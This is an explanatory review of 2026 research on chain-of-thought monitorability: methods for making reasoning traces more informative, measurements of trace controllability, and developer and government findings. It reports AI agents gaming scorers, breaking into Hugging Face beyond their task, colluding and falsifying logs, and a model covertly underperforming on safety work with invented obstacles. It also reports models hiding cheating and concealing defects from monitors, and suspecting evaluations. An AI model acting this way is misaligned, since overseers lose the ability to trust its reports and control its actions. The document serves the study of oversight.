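The experiments also limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace, which discourages the model from giving old phrases new, private meanings. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, Σ (p − q)²/q, where q is an output's probability under the starting model and p is its probability under the trained one. If a trace led to honest code 90% of the time and now does so 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.11. If the rate falls to 50%, the divergence is 1.78, well above the experiments' limits of 0.2 to 1.

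However, the limit ties a trace's meaning to the meaning it had in the starting model. In the repair experiments, the starting model's traces had already deteriorated. If such a model had a private code, the limit would help preserve it.

When a model cheats behind harmless-looking traces, training can raise the reward in two ways. The model might keep cheating but describe it openly, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it might switch to traces that lead to honest work, which they call replacement. The objective does not inherently favor either, so the result depends on which is easier to reach from the starting model.

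### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable for different reasons. The table shows results for the version with the divergence limit.

| Model and measure | Original | Damaged | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened traces: judge's score out of 4 | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Programming: solutions that cheat | not reported | 86.3% | 26.6% |
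| Programming: cheating the monitor detects | not reported | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support: false denials of a defect | 0.7% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials the monitor detects | too few cases | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first test, training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly cut its median trace on a set of hard science questions from 881 tokens to 261. A judge model scored each trace for clarity and completeness, and the shorter traces scored lower. The repair recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the lost score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 24% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

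Longer traces have more room for the missing steps, so we would expect some recovery from length alone. On AIME, three of the four repaired versions lost a larger share of the token savings than they recovered of the lost monitorability. One lost 39% of the savings and recovered only 12% of the monitorability. These figures are noisy because they come from 60 problems, but they suggest the method did little on AIME beyond lengthening the traces.

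The repair didn't reduce accuracy. On AIME, the shortening lowered accuracy from 78% to 59%, and the repair raised it only to 64%, although Anwar and colleagues describe the effect of the shortening as slight. They also tested CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its own trace. A model with more of this control might be better able to hide things. After adjusting for length, the repaired models complied with 6–7% of these instructions, compared with 6% before the repair.

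The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to pass the visible tests for a program while failing hidden ones, and its traces rarely revealed this. The share of its solutions that cheated undetected by the monitor fell from about 85% before the repair to about 17% afterward. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, so the improvement came mainly from the model cheating less. The share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 11% to 49%, although nothing in the reward favored correct code.

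To find out why, Anwar and colleagues had the damaged model write code from the repaired model's reasoning traces. It solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. The damaged model could already write correct programs when given the right kind of reasoning, and the repair made it produce that reasoning more often. A model without this ability might instead have learned to cheat openly, or might not have improved at all.

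When Anwar and colleagues removed the divergence limit, cheating fell to 10.7%, but only 20.7% of programs were correct, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions, up from 2.9%. The results therefore depend heavily on the limit. The researchers chose it for this test by looking at the monitor's hits and false alarms during training, so although the reward itself needs no labels or monitor, they used both to tune the limit.

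The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent. It had trained on synthetic documents that taught it to deny known product defects and then on documents describing a monitor that looks for such concealment. Haskins and colleagues, who devised this test, found that a model could learn from the documents alone to make its traces less revealing. After the repair, false denials fell by more than half, and the monitor caught nearly all that remained. The repaired runs varied widely, and the rate of false denials was 14% after 500 steps and 25% after 700.

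This is the method's best result for monitoring, possibly because of the task. The system prompt told the agent to answer "yes" or "no", so a trace that predicts the answer also predicts whether the agent will deny the defect. A program, by contrast, contains many details besides whether it cheats, and a trace can earn reward by predicting those details instead.

### Models with no deliberate damage

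Anwar and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose traces they had not degraded, on three collections of harmful requests. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the model's response would be safe. Training raised the monitors' balanced accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. On HarmBench, one of the collections, a monitor based on GPT-4.1-nano improved from 60.5% to 70.2%. A probe that read the model's activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so the activations still contained more information about the response's safety than this monitor could find in the text. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the collections and stayed about as common on the third.

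For GPT-OSS-120B before any shortening, the judge's score on the science questions rose only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.84, and the median trace became 44% longer. Accuracy on those questions stayed within a percentage point. When traces are already fairly complete, the method's main drawback is that it makes them longer.

A model that writes more text doesn't necessarily rely on it more. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a method from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). They stopped traces at successive points, generated new endings, and checked whether the last passage before each stop had changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before training, 42% of the original model's traces on the science questions contained at least one such passage. After training, 43–46% did, a difference well within the margin of error.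 For the model with shortened traces, the share rose from 37% to 41–42%.

### Predicting an output and disclosing a goal

This reward closely resembles the mutual-information bonus of Strouse and colleagues, but it uses the trace instead of the goal and the output instead of the action. Neither reward specifies an observer or guarantees that a person can decode the signal. Without the divergence limit, a model that always reversed its descriptions, describing cheating before writing honest code and honest work before cheating, could earn as much as one that described its work accurately.

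Strouse and colleagues reward an agent for revealing a goal that the designer supplied, while Anwar and colleagues reward a model for revealing its next output. If a coding agent's trace contains a plan to change the expected value in a test from 5 to 7, a reader could predict the edit perfectly but could not tell whether the agent was correcting a faulty test or hiding a bug in its own program. Anwar and colleagues' method would give the agent more reward for stating its reason only if the reason also helped to predict some other part of the output.

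The reward also disappears when the output doesn't vary. If a model would take the same harmful action after any trace, no trace makes that action more predictable, so the model gains nothing by disclosing it. An agent with a consistent hidden aim could be close to this case. Its outputs would still differ in wording and detail, but the reward would favor traces that predict those differences.

A model can also make its output predictable by stating the answer in its trace without explaining it, which tells an overseer little about why the model chose that answer. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B in the prompt what kind of trace the reward favored. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26% or 55%, depending on the prompt. But a judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces,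 and they conclude that current models don't generally game it.

In the same test, the model trained on the information reward answered 81.6% of questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, compared with 91.4% for a model trained on the task reward. With the two prompts that described the reward, the information-reward model answered 90–91% correctly, so its lower score may not reflect a lasting loss of capability.

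The Lean experiments show that information and monitorability can diverge. During training with the full reward, the monitor's accuracy tended to be lower when the estimated information was higher (rank correlation −0.42). In programming, the correlation was weakly positive (0.35).

### Whether developers should train on traces

Some researchers think developers should never use traces in training, however well the experiments turn out. Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or the technique they use to inspect that process. He says that if they train on the inspection technique, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see what is going on when they most need to. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that optimizing against a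 detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Such damage could be hard to notice. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some traces during training, and *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how the monitorability tests could miss a serious problem. Suppose a grader lowers the reward only when a trace mentions a misaligned goal, which happens in about 1.5 of every 10,000 training episodes. The model could learn to leave out such goals and nothing else. Its monitorability score would stay the same because the tests measure other things.

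OpenAI still aims not to grade reasoning traces. Its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the trace to a private space where a model can think without punishment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training traces to "look nice", all else equal.

One argument for training on reasoning traces is that developers already train on imperfect substitutes for good behavior, such as another model's opinion of an answer. A model can learn to satisfy that judge without behaving well, yet few people conclude that developers should stop grading answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow optimizing a model's behavior but forbid optimizing its internals, and considers the question empirical. Some things developers care about, such as whether a model acted well only because it thought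 it was being watched, may be easier to specify from its internals than from its answers. The post tentatively favors training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation, so that developers keep tests the model has not learned to satisfy.

Anwar and colleagues' results support a stronger argument, that leaving traces out of the reward doesn't protect them. Traces deteriorated when the reward depended only on the task, when developers rewarded brevity, and when a model read documents about monitoring. If a developer doesn't train traces for monitorability, training still shapes them toward whatever the other rewards favor.

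The objection to training on a monitor's verdict, that penalizing incriminating text rewards a model for deleting it, also applies less directly to this method. The information reward doesn't depend on whether the text looks harmless, and if an admission helps to predict the output, deleting it lowers the reward. But the method still shapes the evidence that overseers rely on, and it can reward only what affects outputs during training. A model that behaved well throughout training but planned to act differently later could earn the full reward without mentioning the plan. Anwar and colleagues deliberately created the three failures they repaired. They leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents and whether its gains last through further training.

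As a possible compromise, Kirchner and colleagues suggested that developers leave the reasoning trace alone and train a second model to explain it to readers. They worried that training pressure on the trace itself could limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intent. Kim and Lee use a similar translator, but they reward it for preserving the solver's answer. For oversight, it would also have to preserve whatever the trace revealed about the agent's aim, and neither paper proposes a way to score that.

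## Measurements of frontier models and incidents

Anwar and colleagues made their models' traces less informative so that they could repair them. Developers and government testers have also tracked the traces of models built for ordinary use, and most of the changes they reported in 2026 were for the worse.

### How well models control their traces

A model that can control what appears in its reasoning trace could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. It is hard to test whether a model would do this without being told to, so researchers measure chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how well the model follows instructions about its trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) pairs benchmark questions with instructions such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every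 sentence, for a total of more than 13,000 tasks.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* measures how often models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like this only 5% of the time. Across 13 models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood what they had to do, and many noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Models follow the same kinds of instruction much better in their final answers.

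Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer. This could be partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to fail, since one capital letter anywhere breaks a lowercase rule. If a model follows the rule in 99% of its sentences and its lapses are independent, it will complete a 50-sentence trace without a lapse 61% of the time and a 300-sentence trace only 5% of the time.

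Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, by more than a factor of ten. Newer Claude models also score lower than older ones. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues hypothesize that the newer models had more reinforcement learning, or that Anthropic had put pressure on the traces of earlier models and later stopped.

Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but could not explain why it was so low or predict whether it would stay low. The company began reporting controllability for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

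### What developers reported by the autumn

The reassurance lasted about six months. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, collected what three developers had disclosed by mid-October.

| Model | CoT controllability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially lower than for earlier models |
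| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Slightly higher than for Claude Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | No higher than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for trace length | Harder to monitor than earlier models, but traces still legible and informative |

Google DeepMind's adjustment for length makes sense for comparing the skill of two models, but an overseer reads traces at their actual length. A newer model that writes shorter traces may control more of them from beginning to end without being more skilled.

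Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but Davies and Bearman report that the scores have been improving in the company's more powerful models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mostly from tests that told the model to do so. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The model had therefore become better able to hide misbehavior while misbehaving less in tests, and an overseer who can no longer rely on the traces has to give those test results more weight. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was deeply worried by the trend and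 that monitorability had no good substitute, according to the news site Transformer.

### What makes traces less necessary

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI researchers looked for the causes of these changes. They tracked controllability and no-CoT capability, which is how difficult a task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. These are proxies for different ways monitoring can fail. A model with high no-CoT capability can do more of its work before it writes anything, so the trace may omit the part that matters. If a model has high controllability, it may still need the trace but could shape what a reader learns from it.

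OpenAI found that four factors moved these proxies:

| Factor | Proxy it can raise |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes to the architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | CoT controllability |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The base model is the model after pretraining on text prediction, before the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent.

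Better prediction is plausibly linked to better unwritten reasoning, because a base model has to predict each token without first writing notes. To predict well what follows "17 times 24 is", for example, the model has to work out 408 internally. Better prediction across billions of such passages requires more of this internal computation. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of this link and urged all frontier developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of task the finished models can do without written reasoning.

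Architecture can have a similar effect. The number of layers limits how much computation an ordinary transformer can do before it writes each token. A "looped" transformer sends information through the same layers several times, so one with 60 layers and three loops could do up to 180 layer-steps before writing the next token. The press reported that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

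A developer who wants to keep the trace necessary could choose a different architecture if looping is the main cause, but would have to accept a weaker base model if the main cause is better prediction. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI said in September that neither architectural changes nor direct pressure on the traces caused the decline in Astra, and attributed it to greater capability. The November study makes architecture harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with OpenAI's account because an architectural change can raise no-CoT capability without explaining most of the change in one particular model.

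Reinforcement learning probably has no single effect on controllability, so a developer would have to measure the effect for each training run. The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, in which the same kind of training made OLMo less controllable. However, OLMo was a small model trained on mathematics, where nothing rewards following instructions about style. Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks, some of which may teach them to follow instructions everywhere, including in the trace.

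OpenAI calls both proxies (no-CoT capability and controllability) imperfect but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The argument is stronger for no-CoT capability than for controllability, because developers try to lower perplexity anyway, while controllability has moved in both directions.

### Whether controllability predicts monitorability

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis tested whether models that control their traces better are harder to monitor in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026). They first asked why compliance is so low, and found that much of the difficulty lies in the first word.

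Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, began their traces with "Okay" more than 99% of the time. When an instruction ruled out that opening, for example by requiring Spanish or capital letters, the probability of "Okay" was still above 98%. The instruction made suitable openings more likely, but their total probability stayed below 0.25%. Blocking the models' habitual openings raised average compliance from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. Adding a worked example raised compliance further, to 49% for Qwen and 37% for OLMo.

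The low scores from March may therefore reflect habit more than inability. A model that writes "Okay" instead of "OKAY" fails the test at its first word. That failure is weak evidence about whether the model could leave an incriminating plan out of the middle of a trace, because doing so doesn't require an unusual first word.

The researchers also found that controllability involves more than one skill. Six of their eight tasks required models to add something to the trace or change its style, and models that did well on one of these tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means that two rankings of the models are identical and −1 means that they are opposite. The other two tasks required models to leave out either a given word or all first-person expressions. These correlated with each other at 0.74, but their average correlation with the first six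 was −0.29. An average over all eight tasks could therefore rise while the ability to leave things out fell, or the reverse.

Van Deventer and colleagues then compared the controllability of 12 models with their scores on six evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each evaluation, a monitor tried to identify something about the model's behavior from its trace, without seeing its final answer.

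| Evaluation | What the monitor looks for | Correlation with adding or restyling text | Correlation with leaving things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA with hints | Influence of a hint | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 and −0.13 |
| WMDP | Deliberately wrong answers | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
| Memory Advice | Influence of stored facts about the user | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
| Scruples | Influence of a suggested moral judgment | Positive | Positive |
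| GPQA Physics | Theorems used in the solution | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 and −0.37 |
| Flaky Tools | A misleading answer about a missing chart | Mixed | Weakly negative |

Models that were better at adding or restyling text in their traces were often easier to monitor, so greater control does not always go with harder monitoring. One possible reason is that generally more capable models both follow instructions better and set out their steps more clearly. Models that were better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor, but only in some of the evaluations.

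None of this is strong evidence. With 12 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.59 in either direction to reach the usual significance level, so even the −0.55 is not significant. Two or three of the 48 correlations would also reach that level by chance. The clearest contrast comes from GPQA Physics, where most models scored near the maximum and small errors could change their order. For these reasons, Van Deventer and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

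Another experiment suggests that controllability is more useful as a warning sign. According to Van Deventer and colleagues, Haskins and colleagues found that it predicted which models would obscure their traces after training on documents about monitoring. This was true of control over sentence openings but not capital letters, so developers would learn more by reporting each type of control separately than by reporting one average. Those models had learned something that gave them a reason to obscure their traces, unlike the 12 models in the October study, whose scores may therefore show little about how they would use the same ability under pressure.

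### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their developers release them, which provides a check on what the developers report. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces an assessment that the institute published in May 2026, based on 25 expert interviews. The institute expected the foundations of oversight to erode without effective intervention.

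The institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its own tests. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The speed also surprised others. Transformer pointed out that Astra's reduced reliance on written reasoning came months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the world.

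UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, and only 4% of cases are left for comparison.

Similarly, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this weakened its tests of the model. Transformer adds that the true rate of suspicion may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. Testers usually detect suspicion by reading the reasoning trace. If traces become less informative, the measured rate could fall while the true rate stays the same, and the tests would seem more trustworthy.

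### Inferring motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated over an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning traces, and a record of the board that included about 63,000 messages.

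Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Several kinds of evidence support this.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks, so looking for answers would explain little of what they did over the following days. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got each answer. Many had also decided that their own task was impossible to solve by permitted means, and they were often right, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible. They therefore needed a way to make an answer look legitimate.

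The messages fit this account. By the day before the attack, most of them were about ways to fool the scoring process, and the search for access to Hugging Face grew out of that work. The behavior of one of the main coordinators also fits. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no connection.

OpenAI had no scorer checking how the agents got their answers, contrary to what they believed, and they could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had. An observer who saw only their actions and assumed they understood their situation would have had trouble explaining why they kept going. Inverse planning has this weakness in general, because a strange action may come from an unusual goal or from a mistaken belief about how to reach an ordinary one. In this case, the agents stated their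 mistaken belief in their traces and messages.

Several agents ran experiments for the group that risked ruining their own chances on the test. This is weaker evidence that they cared about the others than it seems, because some of them wrote that their own chances were already close to zero, so they had little to lose. Others hesitated until another agent pressed them to keep a promise.

At its height, the attack involved more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board. The traces show that agents recognized the activity as unethical and outside the scope of their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to an excerpt from the report quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A researcher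 told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, "doing as asked" would describe their behavior more accurately than "wanting to help", but the investigators did not have the scope to test this.

The incident also complicates the idea that actions are harder to fake than words, because an overseer who learns of an action from a log is relying on text too. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning traces, even though a scorer with full access would have seen those as well. The traces were probably more trustworthy than some of the action logs in this incident, but only because the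 agents hadn't thought to falsify them or hadn't seen the need. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsifying records, but they can't rule out having missed better ones.

A bigger weakness is that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, because six days were far too short for three people to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the analyzing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could have made its motives look better than they were. The investigators checked samples by hand but couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also had no access to the model behind the other 95% of the agents, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see what changed its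 behavior.

OpenAI set the terms of access and could remove confidential information from the report, which readers criticized. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note it. The broad conclusion about motive seems well supported, because the timing of the agents' actions, their messages and their traces are all evidence for it. There is much less evidence for claims about what a typical agent felt toward the others.

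OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. This is a large improvement if Astra would behave the same way outside a test, but Astra often suspects that it is being tested, so the result can't show whether it would.

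### Finding what the monitors missed

The agents in the Hugging Face incident described their plans openly. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, covers a case in which the monitors mostly found nothing. OpenAI's staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it, abandoning solutions that worked or inventing obstacles.

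To find out whether this was a pattern, the researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both versions, which makes it unlikely that the safety version was harder.

This was an intervention test, which relies on a comparison between versions that a monitor reading one piece of work can't make. If an overseer thinks the model is equally likely to be working normally, with a 16% chance of completing an item, or holding back, with a 10% chance, one failure raises the probability that it is holding back from 50% to only about 52%, because failure is common either way. The researchers would need about 490 independent items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting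 a gap of this size at the usual level of significance.

In principle, a monitor could do better by detecting that an obstacle in the trace was invented. But checking whether the obstacle is real can take as much work as the task itself, and honest researchers also give up on promising solutions.

The comparison revealed a difference in behavior, but OpenAI didn't identify exactly what caused it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. An aim such as avoiding objectionable work would fit the evidence. A model might reasonably object to many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have let the overseer know at once that the model was not pursuing the task.

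As in the hint experiments, researchers had to suspect the influence before they could test for it. OpenAI's researchers compared safety work with capabilities work because people had already seen the model behave strangely. If a model held back for a reason nobody had thought of, researchers would catch it only by accident or through a very broad set of comparisons.

### Disclosing the state of monitoring

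Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish a few measurements so that outsiders can follow these trends. They describe trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions and choose one indicator for each.

| Condition | What developers would provide |
|---|---|
| The trace exists, and complex reasoning requires it | Access to raw traces and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
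| People can read the trace | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The trace reflects the model's actual computation | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behaviors that evade it |
| The trace adds to what actions reveal | The difference in performance between monitors with and without the trace |

The order helps with diagnosis. If a monitor starts missing more misbehavior and the legibility score has also dropped, the text itself is probably the first thing to check. Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness, readiness, ease of outside verification, technical effort and the likelihood that developers would agree. They then checked with about ten researchers whether the scores seemed reasonable.

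One reason to publish these measurements is that monitoring can deteriorate gradually without any visible failure, and published figures would reveal the trend while developers could still respond. They might also help developers coordinate. A developer may hesitate to give up a more efficient architecture if competitors will adopt it anyway, and shared figures would show whether the others were holding back too. Developers already publish long safety reports, so adding these measurements would take relatively little work.

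All three developers in the audit report some of the indicators, but none reports the full set. Davies and Bearman say that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, and they take this as evidence that the whole set is feasible. That conclusion is a little generous for faithfulness, since they also find that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for it.

Voluntary figures are hard to verify because developers mostly run their own private evaluations, and outsiders can't reproduce the results without the raw traces. Developers have reasons to withhold the traces, because competitors could train models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information. The proposal therefore gives access only to qualified outsiders. It also lets developers choose the test, so that methods can improve and developers have less opportunity to tune a model to a known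 test. But then figures from different developers might not be comparable, and each developer could choose the test that makes its model look best.

Publicity may not change much either. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputation alone may not be enough, and recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organization, repeat the audit with deeper access.

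Davies and Bearman's proposal excludes the question of whether a monitor covers all the relevant activity, so a developer could accurately report excellent scores on all five indicators for a monitor that was switched off. Coverage mattered in July. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents' activity before the attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.
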